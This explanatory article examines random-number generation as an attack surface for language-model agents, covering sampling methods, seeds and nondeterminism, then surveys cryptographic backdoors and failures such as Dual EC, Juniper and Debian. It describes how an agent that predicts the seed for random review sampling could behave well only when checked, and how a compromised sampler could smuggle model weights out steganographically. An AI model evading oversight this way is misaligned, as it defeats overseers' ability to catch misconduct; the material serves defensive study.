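# Randomness Sources as an Attack Surface for Language Model Agents

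## Where language model agents use random numbers

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A language model agent is a model that uses tools to run code, send messages or edit files with limited human supervision. The software around the model uses random numbers to pick each token. Other parts of the system use them to create identifiers and encryption keys, and sometimes to choose which of the agent's actions a person or another program will review.

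A system's attack surface is all the points at which an outsider can affect it. Sources of random numbers are part of it because most software that draws them assumes that nobody knew the numbers beforehand or picked them. If that assumption fails, the program usually keeps running without an error, and its output looks normal.

### From probabilities to a token

The last step of a model's computation gives a score, or logit, to each entry in its vocabulary, which in some current models has more than 150,000 entries. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For token i with score zᵢ,

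pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that the operator or user controls. A low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. At temperature zero the software makes no draw at all and takes the top token every time, which is known as greedy decoding. Many programs also filter the list before drawing. A top-k filter keeps only the k likeliest tokens, and a top-p filter keeps the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. In vLLM, a widely used open-source program for inference (running a trained model to produce output), the temperature comes first, then the filters, then the random draw.

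The sampler makes the draw. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to build a sampler.

The older and simpler way to pick a token is inverse transform sampling. Suppose an agent has to report on a file, and the model gives "safe" a probability of 0.6, "unsafe" 0.3 and "unknown" 0.1. The sampler adds these in order to get running totals of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0. It then draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and picks the first token whose running total exceeds u. If u is 0.72, the agent writes "unsafe", because 0.72 is above 0.6 but below 0.9. A draw of 0.31 would have produced "safe", and 0.95 "unknown". Each token corresponds to an interval as long as its probability, so over many draws the tokens appear about as often as the model's probabilities specify. In any single draw, the model's probabilities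 are the same whichever token is picked, and the value of u determines what the agent writes.

Gumbel-max sampling produces the same frequencies but draws a separate random number uᵢ for every token in the vocabulary. The sampler converts each number into noise with the formula gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ), adds the noise to the logarithm of the token's probability, and takes the token with the largest sum. With the same three tokens and draws of 0.30, 0.80 and 0.50, the noise values are about −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37. The sums are −0.70 for "safe", 0.30 for "unsafe" and −1.94 for "unknown", so the sampler again picks "unsafe", here because its noise outweighs the higher probability of "safe".

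This reproduces the probabilities exactly. −ln uᵢ behaves like a random waiting time, and dividing it by pᵢ gives a wait that tends to be shorter for more likely tokens. Taking the largest noisy score is the same as taking the token with the shortest wait, and each token has the shortest wait with probability pᵢ. Ruiz, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSampling*, stress a practical advantage: the sampler can add the noise directly to the raw scores, after any temperature scaling, without computing the probabilities, which suits the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most large models.

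Inverse transform sampling uses one random number per token, while Gumbel-max uses one per vocabulary entry for each token. In both methods, the software normally computes all of these numbers from a single starting value and a counter for the position in the text, so the difference matters only to an attacker who doesn't have the starting value.

The sampling method a program uses depends on its version and settings. Rinberg and colleagues list Ollama and the Hugging Face library under inverse transform and vLLM under Gumbel-max. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) states that most modern inference engines use Gumbel-max. This matched vLLM at the time, since an earlier version of its *topk_topp_sampler*, the module that makes the draw, left the main alternative off by default. According to vLLM's documentation as of November 2026, requests with a top-k or top-p filter on NVIDIA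 GPUs normally go to FlashInfer, a library of GPU routines. The module returns to noise-based sampling when no request in a batch sets a filter, or when any request in it carries its own seed.

FlashInfer uses a third technique, rejection sampling, which draws a candidate token and draws again if the candidate falls outside the filter. NVIDIA lists vLLM, SGLang and MLC Engine among the serving programs that have integrated FlashInfer. The classification of Hugging Face is less certain because its library runs on PyTorch, and a programmer on PyTorch's forum reported in *Odd result using multinomial num_samples 1 vs larger sizes* that the random-draw function did not follow the running-total rule when drawing a single sample. The same seed can therefore produce different tokens under two samplers, even when both are statistically correct.

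### Seeds, generators and entropy

Physical processes such as electrical noise or keystroke timing produce numbers that nobody can compute in advance, but they do so slowly. Software therefore relies on a pseudorandom number generator (PRNG), an algorithm that expands a short starting value, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) point out in *One RNG to Rule Them All* that anyone with the seed can compute the whole sequence. The algorithms are public, and Prabhu and colleagues name the Mersenne Twister, Philox and ThreeFry as the most common.

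So the numbers are only as secret as the seed. Entropy measures, in bits, how hard a value is to guess. A seed that is equally likely to be any of 2ᵏ values has k bits of entropy. If a program takes its seed from the clock, in whole seconds, and an attacker knows the day it started, the seed has 86,400 possible values, or a little over 16 bits of entropy. A laptop can try them all almost instantly. Drawing more output does not help, because even a million numbers from that generator can form only 86,400 possible sequences.

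When some values are more likely than others, cryptographers usually measure unpredictability by the attacker's best single guess. In the file report example, guessing "safe" succeeds 60% of the time, which corresponds to 0.74 bits. Averaging over all three answers gives about 1.3 bits, which measures how much information a choice can carry.

A cryptographically secure generator (CSPRNG) must produce output that no feasible computation can distinguish from true randomness while its seed stays secret. Equivalently, it must pass the next-bit test: someone who knows the algorithm and has seen all the output so far cannot guess the next bit noticeably better than by tossing a coin. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator that passes this test passes every other efficient statistical test. Good designs also prevent an attacker who copies the generator's internal state from recovering earlier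 keys. Operating systems provide CSPRNGs. They gather unpredictable events into an entropy pool and use it to seed a cipher or a hash function (a one-way scrambling function).

A fast statistical generator can pass long batteries of tests and still fail this standard, because the tests check for uneven frequencies and simple patterns, not for whether an adversary who knows the algorithm could predict the output. For example, the digits of π are evenly distributed as far as anyone can tell, so a generator that read them out from a secret position would pass ordinary tests. An observer who worked out the position could compute every earlier and later digit. The Mersenne Twister has excellent statistical properties but a similar weakness. Its output is a simple enough function of its internal state that an observer who sees enough output can recover the state and continue the sequence.

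AI developers still have reasons to use fast generators. Prabhu and colleagues consider the overhead of cryptographic constructions untenable for machine learning in general, though they make an exception for uses such as differential privacy, where random noise hides individual people's data. Researchers also want to repeat experiments with the same seed, so they can't keep it secret. These practices are reasonable for choosing words as long as nobody gains by knowing the draws, but using the same practices or the same generator for other purposes becomes a problem when somebody does gain.

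### Why the same seed can give different text

A repeated request with the same seed often returns different text, even when the seed fixes the random numbers. The main cause is unrelated to those numbers.

Computers store most fractions in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after each operation, so the order of additions affects the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example: adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 returns 0.1. The differences inside a language model are far smaller, but the model performs a great many additions.

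The order of addition changes because servers process requests from several users together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding up a row of four numbers. When the row is alone on the chip, the software splits the work between two processing units, which compute a+b and c+d and then combine the results. With four rows to process, each unit takes whole rows and adds a+b+c+d from left to right. Both orders are legitimate, but the last digits of their results can differ. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which no single user can see or control.

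To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. Karvonen and colleagues cite this result as evidence that exact reproduction is rarely possible. Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so different seeds cannot have caused the variation. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After a split like that, the texts drift apart because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. When the lab used routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

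*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that responses also differ significantly when the batch size, number of GPUs or GPU version changes, and that the effects are worst in models that reason at length before answering. Providers can also replace a model without changing its name. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI lets callers supply a seed and returns a "system fingerprint" to help them track such changes, but warns that identical requests may still produce slightly different outputs.

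One reason the same seed can give a request different samples is that, in some software, the random numbers also depend on the request's place in the batch. FlashInfer's documentation warns that this can happen when the request is in a different row. FlashInfer now has an optional mode that ties the numbers to the request, and Zhao and colleagues built the same property into their system.

Full repeatability is possible, but it slows inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its deterministic mode and recommends it mainly for debugging. In tests of 50 trials each, ordinary mode gave as many as 18 distinct outputs, while deterministic mode gave one. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-independent routines can cut a server's throughput by up to 74%. They recovered much of the loss by padding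 every batch to the same size during generation, but their method guarantees repeatability only for a fixed combination of hardware and software.

This numerical noise hinders attackers as well as users, though less than the figure of 80 outputs might suggest. Karvonen and colleagues recomputed outputs on a second system with the same seed, supplying the true preceding text at each step, and found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Predicting a whole passage in advance is harder. If mismatches occurred independently at a rate of 2%, a 100-token prediction would be entirely correct only about 13% of the time. In practice, mismatches probably cluster where two tokens are nearly tied, so a short answer with few near-ties should be much easier to predict than this estimate implies, while a long essay may be infeasible to predict. A provider that removes the noise to make outputs repeatable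 also removes this obstacle for attackers, but makes the outputs easier for an honest party to check.

### Other random draws in an agent system

Token sampling accounts for most of the random numbers in an agent system, but some of the rarer draws matter more individually. When an agent starts a task, the surrounding software typically creates a session identifier, which links the task's messages, files and permissions. If anyone who presents the identifier gets access, an outsider who can guess it can take over the session. If two sessions receive the same identifier, their data may mix. A simple counter would prevent duplicates, but it would not prevent takeovers, because its values are easy to predict.

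Unpredictability matters most for encryption keys and login tokens. An agent that connects to a web service, signs a software release or sets up a user's account relies on keys that a random number generator on its machine produced. The agent may also write the code that produces the keys, and its choice of generator then affects how secure they are.

Agents commonly run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage from mistakes, and operators may start many sandboxes in quick succession. Randomness is hard to obtain at start-up because a new machine has had little time to gather unpredictable events, and a server has no mouse or keyboard to supply them. Operators can save time by copying sandboxes from one saved image, but unless something adds fresh entropy to each copy, every copy inherits the same generator state and produces the same "random" keys and identifiers.

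The last use of random numbers is in supervision. An agent can take far more actions than people can read, so an operator may review a random sample. Karvonen and colleagues sample outputs for the same reason when they check whether a provider is running the model it advertises, since a systematic fault will show up in a random selection. Sampling deters misconduct only if neither the agent nor anyone directing it can predict which actions will be reviewed. If either knew the seed, the agent could behave well in the sample and badly outside it, even if every action were equally likely to be selected.

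### Predict, choose, replace

An attacker can have three different powers over any of these draws, and each calls for a different kind of access.

An attacker who *predicts* random numbers knows them before they take effect but doesn't change anything. The attacker needs the algorithm, which is usually public, and either the seed or the generator's current state. An attacker can guess a seed that has little entropy, find one in a log file, or work out a weak generator's state from its output. In their survey of machine learning software, Prabhu and colleagues found seeds taken from a fixed string or from the system time, which an outsider might work out without access to the machine. The numbers may be all the attacker needs to predict an identifier or a review sample. To predict text, the attacker must also know the model's probabilities at each step, which is feasible for a model whose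 weights anyone can download and much harder for one that runs only on its owner's servers.

To *choose* is to select the seed while the generator works as designed. Sometimes this takes no break-in, because the seed is an ordinary setting. OpenAI accepts one from callers, and SGLang has a seed option for each request. Choosing is harmless when users set the seed for their own questions, but dangerous when one party sets it and another relies on the result, for example when an intermediary passes customers' requests to a model. The attacker cannot adjust individual numbers in the sequence a seed produces, but can try many seeds and keep the one with the most convenient result. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000 turns up after about 1,000 tries on average, but a specific long text may be so improbable that no realistic search would find it.

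To *replace* the numbers themselves, one at a time if need be, the attacker must control some code between the generator and the point of use. Prabhu and colleagues consider a supply-chain attack, in which someone tampers with a software library before its users install it. Rinberg and colleagues consider an attacker who has taken over the inference server and wants to smuggle out the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary-looking answers, a technique known as steganography. In the file example, whoever sets u can make the agent write any of the three words, including "unknown", and inspecting the model later would reveal nothing wrong with it. If the attacker also keeps each word at its proper frequency, each such choice can carry at most the 1.3 bits computed above. Rinberg and colleagues note that known schemes come close to that limit.

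Replacement is the strongest of the three and usually requires the deepest access. A secure generator with a secret, high-entropy seed defends well against prediction, but offers no protection against an attacker who supplies the seed or whose code replaces the generator's output with other numbers.

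## Backdoors and failures recorded in cryptographic systems

Most public knowledge of attacks on random numbers comes from cryptography, where anyone who can predict a generator's output can work out the keys made from it. In one recorded case, the designers very probably built a back door into the generator. More of the recorded failures were accidents, in which a deleted line of code, a clock, a copied machine or a faulty chip instruction left attackers with little or nothing to guess.

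### A secret relation between two constants

Dual EC DRBG (Dual EC) is a pseudorandom number generator from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets security standards for federal computers, published it in 2006 as one of four approved generators.

"EC" stands for elliptic curve, a set of points that satisfy a particular equation, with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding s copies of a point P gives the multiple sP. A computer can find sP from s and P almost instantly, even when s is a 256-bit number. Finding s from P and sP is called the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody has published a method that would solve it in a realistic time on a well-chosen curve.

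Dual EC keeps a secret number s as its state and uses two published points, P and Q. Writing x(·) for the first coordinate of a point, each step computes

new state: s₁ = x(s₀P)

output: r₁ = x(s₁Q)

and the following step will compute s₂ = x(s₁P). The generator drops the top 16 bits of r₁ and releases the other 30 bytes. Without further information, an observer who wants the state from the output has to solve a discrete logarithm.

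Now suppose that someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person takes the output, works out the point s₁Q that it came from, and multiplies by d:

d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P

The first coordinate of s₁P is s₂, the generator's next state, which determines every later output. The 16 missing bits add little work because they leave at most 65,536 candidates to try.

The arithmetic is easier to follow with ordinary numbers. Let Q be 5 and d be 3, so that P is 15. If the state is 4, the output is 4 × 5 = 20. Someone who knows d can multiply 20 by 3 to get 60, which is also 4 × 15, the value that determines the next state. With ordinary numbers, nobody needs d, since anyone can divide 20 by 5 to recover the 4. On the curve, that division is the discrete logarithm problem, and someone who knows d can find the next state without solving it.

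Some d exists for every such pair of points, so the design's security depends on nobody knowing it. Whoever generates the constants can pick d first and compute one point from the other, or derive Q from a public procedure that leaves everyone ignorant of d. The constants look the same either way. A secret, high-entropy seed gives no protection, because a long enough stretch of visible output exposes the state to anyone who knows d. Adam Young and Moti Yung described back doors of this general type in 1997, under the name kleptography, and theorists have since built a formal account of backdoored generators on the same idea.

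An eavesdropper still needs to see some raw output. TLS, the protocol that sets up secure internet connections, exposes some because it sends certain random values in the open (nonces, numbers meant for a single use) and keeps others secret as key material. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, summarise a 2014 experiment that they and several colleagues ran on four TLS libraries. The real d is not public, so the team replaced the constants in each library with a pair whose d they knew, then tried to recover the generator's state from recorded connections. On a small 16-processor cluster, recovery took under three seconds in the worst case for the C version of RSA Security's BSAFE library and about 64 minutes for the Java version. For Microsoft's SChannel, it took between one and three hours.

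The open-source library OpenSSL was harder to attack in some conditions because the attacker had to guess the time in microseconds, a counter and a process number, which OpenSSL mixed into each request. It also had a bug that made its self-test fail whenever a user switched Dual EC on, although the library had passed federal validation. Bernstein and colleagues infer that probably nobody had ever used Dual EC in OpenSSL.

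### From standard to withdrawal

People inside the standards process knew about the problem before the public did. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a workshop that summer, where Q came from. Johnson answered that it was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key", where the private key is d. He added that Q could be generated in a way that avoided this, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had not seen why the answer mattered.

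Two Certicom employees, Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone, had worked out the attack by January 2005. They apparently did not report it to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which was developing a parallel standard, but Niels Ferguson of Microsoft did later that year. According to Kelsey, the NSA replied that it had generated the two points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for certification.

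In 2003, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had a nearly finished draft standard on random number generation that did not include Dual EC. The United States was the only country to object to the whole draft, and it supplied a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC with the same constants. ISO published a standard containing Dual EC in 2005.

The first public criticism of Dual EC came in March 2006, when Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian mathematician, showed that its output was measurably biased. In May, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko of Eindhoven improved on his attack. The obvious fix was to release far fewer bits at each step. This would also have closed the back door, because its user would have had too many missing bits to guess. NIST published the standard in June 2006 without fixing the bias. Dual EC was also thousands of times slower than the alternatives.

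In August 2007, Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow explained in a short talk at the field's main annual conference how whoever generated the constants could predict the output. That November, the security writer Bruce Schneier told readers of *Wired* not to use the generator under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers, and it kept the algorithm. In an appendix to its standard, NIST described how users could generate their own points but recommended against doing so, and a separate rule required any product seeking federal certification to use the published points.

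In September 2013, *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption*, by Ball, Borger and colleagues, drew on documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had given to journalists. It described an NSA programme that spent more than $250 million a year, in part to make commercial products "exploitable". It also reported that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the agency had engineered a fatal weakness in a 2006 NIST standard. The article does not name Dual EC, but no other standard fits its description of a weakness that two Microsoft cryptographers found in 2007.

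NIST immediately advised against using the generator. NIST (2014) removed it from the draft of the revised standard in April 2014, and the final revision made the removal formal in 2015. The 2014 announcement gives two reasons, NIST's own evaluation and "the lack of public confidence in the algorithm", but does not state that a back door existed. Almost seven years passed between the public warning and the withdrawal. Dozens of commercial libraries offered the generator during that time, although an explanation of the attack was publicly available.

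### BSAFE and the default setting

Dual EC was slow and biased, and there was a published warning against it. It still came into use because it was the default generator in BSAFE, a toolkit from RSA Security that other companies built into their own products.

In December 2013, Reuters reported in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (Menn, 2013) that RSA had received $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. Two unnamed people familiar with the contract gave the figure, which was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year. Several current and former employees told Menn that government officials had misled the company by presenting Dual EC as a secure advance.

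In a reply that Schneier quotes in *NSA Spying*, RSA "categorically" denied a secret contract to build in "a known flawed random number generator". This wording does not rule out a contract for a generator that RSA believed to be sound, which is roughly what Menn's sources described. RSA also said that it had made Dual EC the default in 2004 as part of an industry-wide effort to develop stronger encryption, in which the NSA then had a trusted role. If so, BSAFE's customers were relying on the generator two years before NIST approved it.

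### Juniper and the changed constant

Companies and government agencies used Juniper Networks' NetScreen firewalls to run virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted links across the public internet. On December 17, 2015, Juniper announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the firewalls' operating system, and that this code could let a knowledgeable attacker decrypt VPN traffic.

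*Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs the history by reverse-engineering dozens of ScreenOS versions from nearly a decade. In October 2008, Juniper added Dual EC in version 6.2, using its own point Q instead of the NSA's. The company later told customers that this was safe because ScreenOS used Dual EC only to feed an older generator, and only the older generator's output left the device.

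The second generator never ran in the default configuration. Two routines in the program shared one loop counter. The routine that reseeded the generator left the counter at its final value, so the loop that should have called the second generator didn't run. The routines also shared a storage area, which still held the raw output of Dual EC, so the device used that output instead. The same release lengthened ScreenOS's unencrypted nonces from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs at least about 26 bytes of output from one step to recover Dual EC's state, so the old length would have blocked the attack.

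The 2008 release also made ScreenOS generate its nonces in advance, usually before the matching keys. An eavesdropper who knew d could then often decrypt a connection from a recording of that connection alone. Checkoway and colleagues note that, as far as anyone knows, Juniper's own engineers made all of these changes.

In 2012, someone with access to Juniper's source code made a small unauthorised edit, replacing the first coordinate of Q and the answer that the built-in self-test expected. After that, anyone who knew the d for the new Q could decrypt the traffic, while anyone who knew the d for the old Q, if anyone did, no longer could. By tampering with the supply chain once, the intruder became able to predict random numbers in every device that installed the official update.

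To confirm the analysis, Checkoway and colleagues bought a NetScreen device and installed firmware with a Q whose d they knew. They recorded connections under three VPN configurations and decrypted each one from its own packets.

To anyone without d, output under the intruder's constant was indistinguishable from output under Juniper's. An accredited laboratory had certified ScreenOS believing that it used the second generator, and had not noticed that this generator never ran. After the 2015 announcement, several experienced researchers who expected to find a bug in the routine overlooked the shared counter until one of them, Willem Pinckaers, spotted it. In October 2013, more than a year after the intruder had replaced Juniper's constant, the company assured customers that ScreenOS used its own constant. Juniper's first repair in 2015 restored the old constant and kept Dual EC. The company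 committed to removing Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' findings.

The evidence for the intruder's identity is weaker. Reuters reported in 2020 that Juniper had told members of Congress that an unnamed national government had converted the mechanism first created by the NSA. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) attributes the change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. In response, China's foreign ministry objected to attribution without conclusive evidence.

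Bloomberg also reports that Juniper made the 2008 decision because the Pentagon had tied some future contracts to the use of Dual EC, according to a former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees. The company agreed although its engineers knew of the suspicions, they said. Some of the report's dates conflict with the firmware. It dates the intruders' second back door, a hidden administrator password, to 2014, but Checkoway and colleagues found that password in a version from April 2013. This doesn't refute the attribution, but it is a reason to treat the report's details with caution.

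### Evidence about intent

Mathematically, anyone who knows d can predict Dual EC's output, and whoever generated the constants could have known d. The experiments on TLS and the NetScreen device show that the attack works in real products. Juniper's announcement and the firmware show that an outsider changed the constant in the NetScreen device.

Nobody has publicly produced the NSA's d or a message that the agency decrypted with it, so the claim that the NSA planned the back door is an inference. It is a strong one, based on the reported memos, the instruction to Johnson not to discuss a safer Q, the certification rule that tied products to the original points, and the reported payment to RSA.

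A revision from March 2007 is further evidence. In the 2006 version, mixing extra input into the generator before each request would often have blocked the attack. The 2007 version added a step that made the attack work despite the extra input. The step's official purpose was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the generator's state, but Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler and faster change would have protected them better.

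The defence offered for the NSA is weak. Richard George, a former technical director at the agency, said in 2014 that it had wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to adopt something so ugly and slow. That expectation is hard to reconcile with a payment to make the generator the default in a commercial toolkit. In January 2015 Michael Wertheimer, then the NSA's director of research, called the failure to drop support after the 2007 warning "regrettable". In saying so, he conceded bad judgement about the response but did not address the design.

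A discovery in October 2026 about the origins of NIST's standard elliptic curves is a useful check on this sort of reasoning. The NSA had also supplied the seeds for these curves, which protect a large share of internet traffic, and had never explained them. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had hashed a joke about deserving a raise. Others suspected that the agency had searched for a seed that produced a secretly weak curve.

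The NIST curve seeds turned out to come from drand48, a basic generator found on most Unix systems, initialized with the time of day in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, repeated the calculation independently. By his estimate, an agency free to pick any second in those two years, and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each, would have had barely 30 bits of choice, while the attack that critics had proposed needed about 70. The low entropy is reassuring here because it left the NSA so little room to select a curve that suited it. The procedure yields about twice as many acceptable seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why.

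So constants that looked as suspicious as Q proved innocent. The finding covers the curves but not Q, whose origin is still unexplained. The surrounding evidence separates the two cases, since an unexplained constant is weak evidence of a back door by itself.

### Debian's missing lines

Anyone could exploit the accidental failures without knowing a secret relation, because there were few enough possible keys to list. In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, was getting warnings from a memory-error checker about two lines in OpenSSL's random number code. He asked on an OpenSSL mailing list about removing the lines, and a developer there supported the idea if it helped with debugging. One of the lines mixed unpredictable data into the generator's pool.

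Without it, only the process ID, a number that Linux assigns to each running program, varied from one run to the next. The usual maximum was 32,768, so each combination of processor type, key type and key length had about 32,768 possible keys, or 15 bits of entropy. The keys were of normal length and would have passed any test applied to one key at a time.

The change entered Debian's development version in September 2006 and spread to systems derived from Debian, including Ubuntu. Luciano Bello, a Debian developer, discovered the fault, and the project published its advisory on May 13, 2008. Researchers soon generated complete lists of the weak keys, so an attacker could log in to some servers by trying every key on a list.

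Users had to replace every key made on an affected machine. They also had to replace any DSA key they had used on one, even if the key had been generated securely elsewhere. Each DSA signature needs a fresh secret number, and anyone who can guess that number can compute the signing key from the signature. Scott Yilek and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 secure web servers daily after the announcement and found 751 with vulnerable certificates. About 30% of the servers that were vulnerable at the start were still vulnerable almost six months later.

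### Keys with a factor in common

An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes. Factoring this product is very hard if the primes are well chosen, but Euclid's algorithm can quickly find a prime that two products share. For example, it finds the common factor 7 of 77 and 91 without factoring either number, and division then gives the other factors, 11 and 13. Anyone who has two RSA public keys with one prime in common can therefore factor both.

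In *Mining Your Ps and Qs* (2012), Nadia Heninger, Zakir Durumeric, Eric Wustrow and Alex Halderman tested whether keys in use on the internet had been made with proper random numbers. They scanned the whole public internet and collected millions of keys from web servers and from SSH, the standard system for remote login. By comparing the keys, they obtained the RSA private keys of about 64,000 web hosts, or 0.5% of those they scanned. They also computed the DSA private keys of 1.03% of SSH hosts, whose signatures had reused secret numbers. At the same time, a separate team led by Arjen Lenstra reported that about two in every thousand RSA keys it had collected offered no security.

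Most of the affected machines were routers, firewalls and similar devices that generated their keys the first time they started up, when entropy is scarcest, so many identical devices began from the same state. They all produced the same key if nothing disturbed the generator, but if the clock ticked over between the first prime and the second, their keys shared only one prime. One family of IBM server management cards could generate only nine primes, which allow 36 different keys.

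The survey gives no single date for the start of the fault, because the weakness came from how several products started up, and some had been in use for years. It measured exposure and did not trace any theft to the weakness. Each owner would have seen an ordinary key, and only someone with millions of keys to compare could notice the problem.

### Wallets with 32 bits

The harm from weak randomness is easier to measure in cryptocurrency, because whoever has the private key can spend the money. Many people created bitcoin wallets with Libbitcoin Explorer, a command-line program. In versions 3.0.0 to 3.6.0, its command for generating a new secret used the Mersenne Twister, seeded with 32 bits of the system time. A user who asked for 256 bits received 256 bits, but there were only 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible secrets, and a home computer can try them all in days.

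Attackers emptied a large number of these wallets on July 12, 2023, after smaller thefts in the weeks before. Victims and volunteer researchers traced the cause and published it in August, about six years after the faulty version first appeared. They named the flaw Milk Sad, after the first two words of the recovery phrase that the program produces when the clock value is zero. They estimated the losses at over $900,000. The program's developers maintained that their documentation had warned against using the command for this purpose.

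In August 2025 the analytics company Arkham reported an earlier and far larger theft. Someone had taken more than 127,000 bitcoin, then worth about $3.5 billion, from the Chinese mining pool LuBian in December 2020, and the theft had gone publicly unnoticed for over four years. Arkham attributed it to keys that an attacker could find by exhaustive search, and the Milk Sad researchers matched LuBian's wallets to the same kind of 32-bit Mersenne Twister seed.

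The match is strong technical evidence of how the theft was possible, but not of who carried it out. In October 2025 US prosecutors filed to seize about 127,000 bitcoin that they tied to the businessman Chen Zhi, and blockchain researchers identified these as the LuBian coins. The prosecutors did not explain how the government had gained control of them.

### Copied machines

Virtual machines, simulated computers that run as programs on real ones, have long had the same problem as sandboxes copied from one saved image. An operator can save a virtual machine's complete state, including its random number generator, in a snapshot and resume it repeatedly. Although an attacker may have had to guess among 2²⁵⁶ possible states before the copy, one machine's output can reveal the other's afterwards.

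In experiments reported in 2010, Thomas Ristenpart and Scott Yilek found that browsers reused secret values in TLS connections after being resumed from a virtual machine snapshot. A web server also signed two different messages with the same secret number, which exposed its DSA signing key. In 2014 Adam Everspaugh and colleagues tested the Linux random number generator on several virtual machine platforms and found cases in which it produced the same sequence every time it resumed from a given snapshot.

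These were laboratory results, and they document harm only to the researchers' own machines. The repair still took a long time. A widely adopted mechanism, in which the host notifies a virtual machine that it is a copy so that the machine can reseed its random number generator, reached the Linux kernel only in 2022.

### A processor that returned zeros

Some processors have a built-in source of physical randomness, which software reads with an instruction such as RDSEED. The instruction returns a value and sets a flag showing whether the value is valid. In October 2025 Gregory Price, an engineer at Meta, reported to Linux developers that AMD's Zen 5 processors could return zero and still set the flag for success. Under heavy memory load, zeros made up more than 10% of the results flagged as successful in his tests.

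AMD confirmed that the fault affects the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction but not the 64-bit form. It advised software makers to use the 64-bit form or treat a result of zero as a failure until they had installed corrected microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip. The first Zen 5 processors had gone on sale in the summer of 2024, more than a year earlier.

The number of possible seeds, and therefore the damage, depends on how a program uses the value. A program that used one 32-bit reading as its whole seed could have a seed that anyone can guess. Operating systems normally mix several sources, so the failure of one source would do much less harm. AMD's advisory rated the fault as high severity, but no theft or broken key has been publicly linked to it.

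### From keys to words

Ordinary randomness tests would have caught very few of these faults, because they examine one stream of numbers, and most of the faults could be detected only by comparing machines or knowing a secret. The exceptions were the bias in Dual EC, which mathematicians found before NIST approved the standard, and the zeros from RDSEED, which are obvious but appear only under load. Checkoway and colleagues contrast the Debian fault, which observers could detect from outside, with Juniper's changed constant, which no measurement would have revealed.

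The public cases cannot be used to estimate how common deliberate tampering is, because shared primes and emptied wallets leave traces, whereas a competent backdoor leaves none. Even known problems were sometimes slow to be fixed, and Dual EC was withdrawn only seven years after the warning about it. In most cases, many users relied on a single component they had never examined, such as an operating system's cryptography library, a vendor's toolkit or a popular model of firewall. Agent systems similarly depend on a few widely shared libraries and images.

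For the keys and login tokens that agents use, the cases apply without any adjustment.

The recorded cryptographic failures are much less informative about the draws that pick a model's words. An attacker who predicts a key can read a year of recorded traffic or empty a wallet, whereas one who predicts a draw learns only which word the model will choose, and must also know the probabilities to do so. In most settings the word appears on the screen a moment later anyway. Knowing it early is useful if someone can act on it first, as in a rigged lottery, or if the draw decides something meant to stay hidden, such as which actions a reviewer will check.

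Text also reveals much less about the generator's output than a nonce does. A NetScreen nonce exposed 240 bits of one step's raw output. With the running-total sampler, the word "safe" in the earlier file report reveals only that the draw fell below 0.6, which is less than one bit. An observer of text would have to combine many such hints to work back to the generator, and none of the cryptographic cases shows whether that is practical.

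## What theory proves about random numbers from an untrusted source

After an intruder changed a constant in Juniper's firewalls, nobody without the matching secret could distinguish the new output from the original. Cryptographers had known since the 1980s that such concealment was possible, and they have since proved a good deal about its limits.

### Leaks in correct-looking output

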